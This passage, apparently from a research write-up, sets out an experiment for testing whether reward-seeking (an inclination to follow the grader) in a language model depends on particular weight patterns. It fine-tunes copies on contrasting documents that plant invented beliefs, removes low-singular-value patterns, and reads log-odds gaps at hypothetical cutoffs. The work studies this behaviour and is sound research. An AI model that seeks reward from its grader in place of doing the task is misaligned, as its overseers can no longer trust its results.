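For reward-seeking, the analyst would take a late checkpoint, remove the variables that count as fine on the chosen axis, and only then train the two copies on the contrasting documents. The order matters because, given what Staats and colleagues found about fine-tuning, the invented beliefs may lie mainly in patterns with small singular values. Removing those patterns after training could close the gap between the copies by erasing the beliefs, while leaving the inclination to follow the grader intact. Even in the right order, the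 analyst should check for each removal that the model can still write working code and recall what the documents said.

Repeating this at several cutoffs would show how the gap changes. Suppose the analyst keeps 1,000 patterns, then 500, then 250, applies the same rescaling rule each time, and finds gaps of 0.8, 1.2 and 1.8 in log-odds. This steady growth by a factor of 1.5 would be the first sign that reward-seeking is relevant along that axis. A gap that stayed at 0.8 would suggest that it is marginal, and a gap that fell to 0.4 and then 0.2 would suggest that it is irrelevant. All three conclusions depend on the rescaling rule, so the analyst would have to fix that rule and the tolerance before the first measurement.
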